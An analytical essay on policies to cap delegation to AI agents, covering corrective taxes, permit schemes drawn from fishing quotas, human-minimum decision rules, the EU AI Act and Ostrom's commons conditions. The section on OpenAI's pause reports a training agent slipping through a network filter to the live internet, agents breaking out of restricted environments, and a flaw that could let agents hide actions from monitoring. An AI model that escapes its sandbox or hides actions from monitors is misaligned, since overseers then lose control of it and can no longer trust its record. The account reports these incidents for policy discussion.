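If a profession waits too long to take work back, few of its members may still be able to do it. A cap would instead limit delegation from the start. Because no single number measures both dependence and independence, any workable cap has to limit something narrower, such as the tasks a firm automates or the models a company may sell. A government could charge for delegation, ration it with permits, require people to take part in certain decisions, or stop the companies that supply the agents.

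### A charge for each task

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model firms that automate too much because their rivals bear most of the sales lost when a worker is dismissed. Of the six policies they compare, only a corrective tax brings automation to the level that would maximise the firms' combined profit. In the example of ten firms, automating a task cost the other nine £31.50 in sales. If the government charged the firm £31.50 per automated task, it would automate 35% of its tasks instead of 66.5%.

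In the model, a basic income doesn't remove a firm's incentive to dismiss workers, because people receive it whatever the firm does. It may raise every firm's sales, but the next dismissal still saves a firm £70 in costs and loses it only £3.50 in sales. A tax on capital income doesn't remove the incentive either. If the government takes a fifth of all profits, a firm's most profitable choice before the tax is still its most profitable choice after it.

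Retraining helps somewhat. Suppose it let dismissed workers recover 60% of their lost pay instead of 30%. Each automated task would then reduce the ten firms' combined sales by £20 instead of £35, and the best level of automation would rise to 50%, but the firms would still automate 68%. Giving workers shares in the firms also narrows the gap without closing it.

The firms could try to agree to stop at 35%. But a firm that broke the agreement and went back to 66.5% would gain about £5 per task, averaged over all its tasks, while costing the other nine almost £10 between them. The firms in the model choose only once, though, and real firms that deal with each other every year could punish one that broke the agreement. Real firms might also have to persuade a competition authority that their agreement wasn't a cartel.

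The tax could shrink over time if the government spent the revenue on retraining, because each dismissal would then do less harm. But the tax would be hard to collect, because real firms don't always automate by dismissing someone. If a bookkeeper retires and two colleagues absorb her work with an agent's help, a tax inspector would struggle to say how many tasks the firm had automated. A new competitor that had never employed bookkeepers would have no dismissals to tax.

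Charging for computing power would be simpler, since vendors already bill customers for it. But this would also tax safety checks. A firm that paid for a second AI model to review its agent's actions would owe more than a firm that let the agent run unchecked.

Meng proposes a tax on AI use that rises with society's reliance on AI. The tax depends on the ratio of total cognitive debt to total skill, written Ω. In one version of the model, the chance of a crisis in any period is

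1 − *e*^(−*λM*Ω^*γ*)

where *M* measures how far a few AI systems dominate the market, and *λ* and *γ* set how quickly the danger grows. Suppose *λM* is 0.1 and *γ* is 2, which are invented values. The chance of a crisis is then about 2.5% when Ω is 0.5, 9.5% when it is 1 and 33% when it is 2. The losses in a crisis grow as well, so a fixed charge would be too high at low levels of reliance or too low at high ones. Halving *M* when Ω is 2 would reduce the chance from 33% to 18%, which suggests that more variety among AI systems could do some of the tax's work.

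To enforce a cap, the government would have to measure Ω, which people in the model can't observe, so officials would have to test how samples of workers perform without AI every year. They would also have to exempt people who use AI as a tutor or to check their own reasoning, since Meng doesn't count that as handing over the thinking. A vendor could then avoid the cap by marketing the same product as a tutor.

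The tax would also be hardest to defend after a crisis, when it was most needed. Meng argues that people under pressure to produce will respond to an AI failure by using more AI to repair the damage. Their reliance on AI would then increase, and so would the tax, just as struggling firms were asking for relief.

### Permits, and what happened with fish

Instead of setting a charge and waiting to see how much people delegate, a government could fix the amount and issue permits for it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which approach does better when the regulator doesn't know exactly how much people gain from an activity. Applied to delegation, the expected advantage of a charge over a fixed quantity is

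*σ*²(*c* − *d*)/(2*c*²)

Here *σ*² is the variance of the regulator's error about the gain, *c* is how quickly the gain from one more grant falls as the total grows, and *d* is how quickly the harm from one more grant rises. A charge is better than a fixed quantity when *c* is larger than *d*, and worse when *c* is smaller. The choice matters more when *σ*² is large, as it probably is for AI agents, because their usefulness changes from month to month.

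In the community of 1,000 people, where each delegator gained 10 and it was best for 500 to delegate, fixing the number of delegators works much better than a charge if the regulator slightly misjudges the gain. Suppose the regulator sets a charge of 10. If each delegator's true gain is 10.50, everyone pays and delegates, and the community's net gain is only 500 even if it gets the charges back. If the true gain is 9.50, nobody delegates and the net gain is zero. With 500 permits, the net gain would be 2,750 in the first case and 2,250 in the second, within 7 of the best possible result in both cases.

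A charge is better than permits when each grant does the same harm, however many there are. If an agent's unused restaurant booking always costs the restaurant £20, then £20 is the right charge, and setting it doesn't require knowing what the booking was worth to the customer. Permits seem better suited to the loss of people who can check AI's work, because the harm might rise sharply once few of them are left. But nobody knows at what number that would happen, and a limit that let the number fall below it would not prevent the sharp rise in harm.

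Canada made this mistake with the cod off Newfoundland. The government set catch limits through the 1980s, but its scientists overestimated how many fish there were. The stock collapsed, and in 1992 the government closed the fishery.

Other fishing quotas have done better. Often the government sets a total catch for the year and gives each boat owner a share to use or sell. Before Alaska's halibut fishery adopted shares in 1995, crews raced for the fish, and the season in the main areas had shrunk to a few days a year. Afterwards it lasted about eight months. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), by Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham, covered 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had tradable shares. By 2003, fisheries with shares were about half as likely as the others to have collapsed (defined as a catch below a tenth of the fishery's record). The true effect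 could be smaller, because governments may have introduced shares mainly where management was already good, and a small catch doesn't always mean that few fish remain.

A government can cap the halibut catch by weight, which an inspector can check at the dock. To cap delegation to AI agents, it would have to choose a unit, such as the number of agents, the hours they run or the actions they take without approval. Vendors would do most of the enforcement because they have the records, but people running freely available models on their own computers could escape it.

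The choice of unit would also change how people delegate. After Canada began limiting the number of salmon boats in British Columbia in 1969, owners replaced small boats with bigger ones. Similarly, if the number of agents were limited, firms would give each one more to do. If the limit applied to unapproved actions, a vendor could add a button that approved five hundred actions at once.

Somebody would also have to decide who received the permits. Governments have often divided fishing shares among boats according to their past catches, which gives crews a reason to fish harder before the scheme begins. If firms expected permits in proportion to how much they already delegated, announcing a cap would speed up delegation.

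### A minimum number of people

Moon and Boudreaux recommend separate limits for particular fields rather than one for the whole economy. They suggest that in fields such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure, policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in the groups that can settle a decision. Each field's minimum would depend on what makes its decisions legitimate and how easily people could reverse them.

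Such a rule could apply to seats or to votes. On a five-member board that decides by majority, reserving four seats for people would let any three of them pass a measure without AI. Suppose the rule instead allowed three AI members but required every majority to include two people. Each of the two human members would have a veto, but they couldn't pass anything without an AI member's vote.

Rules of this kind already exist. Large airliners fly with two pilots. Since 2018, the European Union's data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, two competent people will generally have to confirm an AI system's remote identification of a person from their face or another physical feature before anyone acts on it.

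A regulator can count signatures more easily than it can count delegation, and a person affected by a decision can ask a court whether anyone signed it. But a signature requirement is also easy to evade, because signing takes almost no time. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the account is right, doctors formally made all of those decisions with almost no time to review them.

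A regulator could require a minimum time per case or plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Either would cost the firm more, and neither would help if an AI agent had removed the best options before a person saw the list. The minimum also covers only chosen fields, so delegation could keep growing in other fields. That may be acceptable if the chosen fields are where people most need to keep control.

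### OpenAI's pause

A supplier can stop an agent without counting its users. OpenAI came closest to testing this in September 2026, when it paused work on its most capable models.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training was doing a search exercise in which it had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filter and reached the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet*. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) adds that the agent sent at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. In response, OpenAI ended that training run for good, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until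 it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had searched its systems for others.

OpenAI ended its 11-day pause on October 1, resuming training and internal use, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws and that none offered an easy way to reach the internet unseen by its monitors.

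Outsiders had little means of judging whether OpenAI resumed too early. It announced the resumption on October 23, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses found during a separate review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026).

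The pause also had little to do with the total. It interrupted OpenAI's own research, and nothing in these reports suggests that customers lost access to their agents. OpenAI decided which models counted as its most capable and didn't name them when it announced the pause. An earlier two-week pause, which OpenAI described in August, also applied to training models intended for release. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

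If a supplier cut off all its customers' access to a model, a hospital that relies on an agent for discharge letters would lose it at the same moment as every other user. So the more people depend on a model, the harder it is to order such a stop, even when nobody can control what the model is doing.

### Limits on capability

Other proposals would restrain how capable AI becomes. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new leading model to help build more capable ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. In a commons problem, one would expect a company to do less alone than it asks everyone to do together.

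Amodei wants Congress to make such limits law. A law could restrict the computing power companies use to make AI more capable, or forbid them to train or release models above a certain capability without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's leaders also proposed a limit, which would rise as safety methods improved, but they didn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

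A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which records how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower figures are better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, a logarithmic version of the measure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that developers test on different data, and that training after the first stage can make a model more capable without changing the figure. A company could therefore comply with a limit on perplexity and still release a much more capable agent.

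Even a perfect limit on capability wouldn't cap delegation, because people can give more autonomy to the agents they already have. Such a limit might slow the growth of the total, because there would still be some work that agents can't do.

### What the law limits

The European Commission can act against a provider that won't stop voluntarily. Since August 2, 2026, it has had powers under the AI Act to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the kind most agents run on. It can demand documents, test a model, and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

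These powers apply to one model at a time, and the Commission needs a reason connected with that model, such as a breach of the rules or evidence of danger. The Commission can consider the number of users when it decides whether a model poses a systemic risk, along with the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act presumes a large reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Classification brings extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents, but it doesn't limit how many businesses can use the model.

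No law in force by December 2026 appears to limit the total autonomy given to AI agents. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how much people use their models. The United States came closer to a cap in January 2025, when it adopted a rule limiting how much advanced computing power most countries could buy from American suppliers. The rule was about national security, and the Trump administration dropped it in May, two days before companies had to comply.

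### Ostrom's conditions

People who share a resource sometimes limit its use without a government. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom examined communities that had managed pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries, and others that had failed. She identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet. The table applies them to a profession, using accountants as the example, and to society as a whole.

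| Ostrom's condition | Accountants with a professional body | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on what the resource is and who may use it | Mostly met, since members need a licence | Not met, since anyone can run an agent |
| Rules suited to local conditions | Possible, with different rules for payroll and audits | Hard to meet with one general rule |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | Met for members, but rarely for clients | Met only indirectly, through elections |
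| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Possible, if inspections of members' work covered AI | Mostly not met, since vendors hold the records |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Met, from warnings to expulsion | Mostly not met |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Partly met by disciplinary panels | Rarely met, since courts are slow |
| Governments accept users' right to make rules | Often met, within competition law | Met for some groups only |
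| Local groups that belong to larger ones | Partly met by national and international bodies | Barely met |

A profession therefore has a reasonable chance of limiting its own delegation, but society as a whole has a poor one. Ostrom's successful communities were also smaller, with about 50 to 15,000 people who relied heavily on the resource and expected to keep dealing with each other. Still, their success shows that an agreement like the one among Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's ten firms doesn't have to fail. The villagers had the same temptation to cheat, but their neighbours watched them and fined those who did.

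One of Ostrom's cases suggests a rule that wouldn't require anyone to count the total. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a regulation of 1517 forbade people to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. An accountants' body could allow a firm to delegate only as many tax returns to agents as its staff could prepare without AI, and check that capacity with a yearly drill. The rule would limit firms' dependence on agents while leaving them free to let agents act independently. Firms would object to paying for staff they rarely needed, but the body could reply that every competitor had to pay too.

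AI developers are another possible community, since only a few companies build the leading models and they know each other well. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, which is a partial step towards independent monitoring. But the developers have not agreed on penalties, and the people most affected by their choices have no part in making the rules.

### What a cap would cost, and who would control it

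A cap is worth having only if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits it gives up. In the version of the 1,000-person community where the harm was a tenth as large, letting everyone delegate produced a net gain of 9,000. A cap of 500 delegators would reduce that gain to 4,750. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth, so a strict overall cap could easily do more harm than it prevents.

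A cap on actions without human approval could make agents less safe. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the AI classifier blocked far more of them than the human testers did. Replacing the classifier with human approvals would lower officials' measure of AI independence, but might let more of the dangerous commands through.

Work can also move abroad. If one country taxed automated bookkeeping, a firm could buy the service from a company elsewhere. Donald Trump has made the national version of this objection, saying that the United States won't be "putting on brakes" because it is ahead of China. The objection is strong against limits on model training or office work, which people can do almost anywhere. It is weaker where the result has to come back to the country that made the rule. A tax office can refuse a return that lacks a named accountant's confirmation, wherever the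 agent ran. The AI Act also covers foreign companies that sell their models in the EU.

Relabelling is harder to prevent. Vendors could avoid a cap on AI agents by calling their products workflow software, but a cap on everything that acts without approval would include thermostats and payroll software, which was paying wages without anyone approving each payment long before AI agents existed. Regulators can avoid having to decide what the cap covers by writing rules about outcomes, such as who must check a tax return before a firm files it, but those rules would regulate one activity at a time and would not cap the total.

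Whoever set a cap would gain power over everyone who wanted to delegate to AI agents. A permit office would decide which firms could use agents and would learn much about what they did with them. Established companies would have a strong incentive to influence it. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of promoting fear so it could write rules to protect itself from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this accusation because companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, while the debate over AI is public, UA.News reports. His argument applies better to the passing of a law than to the years afterwards, when officials and companies would settle the number of permits in meetings that few voters followed.

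The government would also have to decide whether the cap applied to its own agents. If it limited its citizens' use of AI while automating its police and army, it would gain power over them just as it came to need them less. Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind of outcome when one societal system is used to correct another. The government could justify the exemption by pointing to rivalry with other states.
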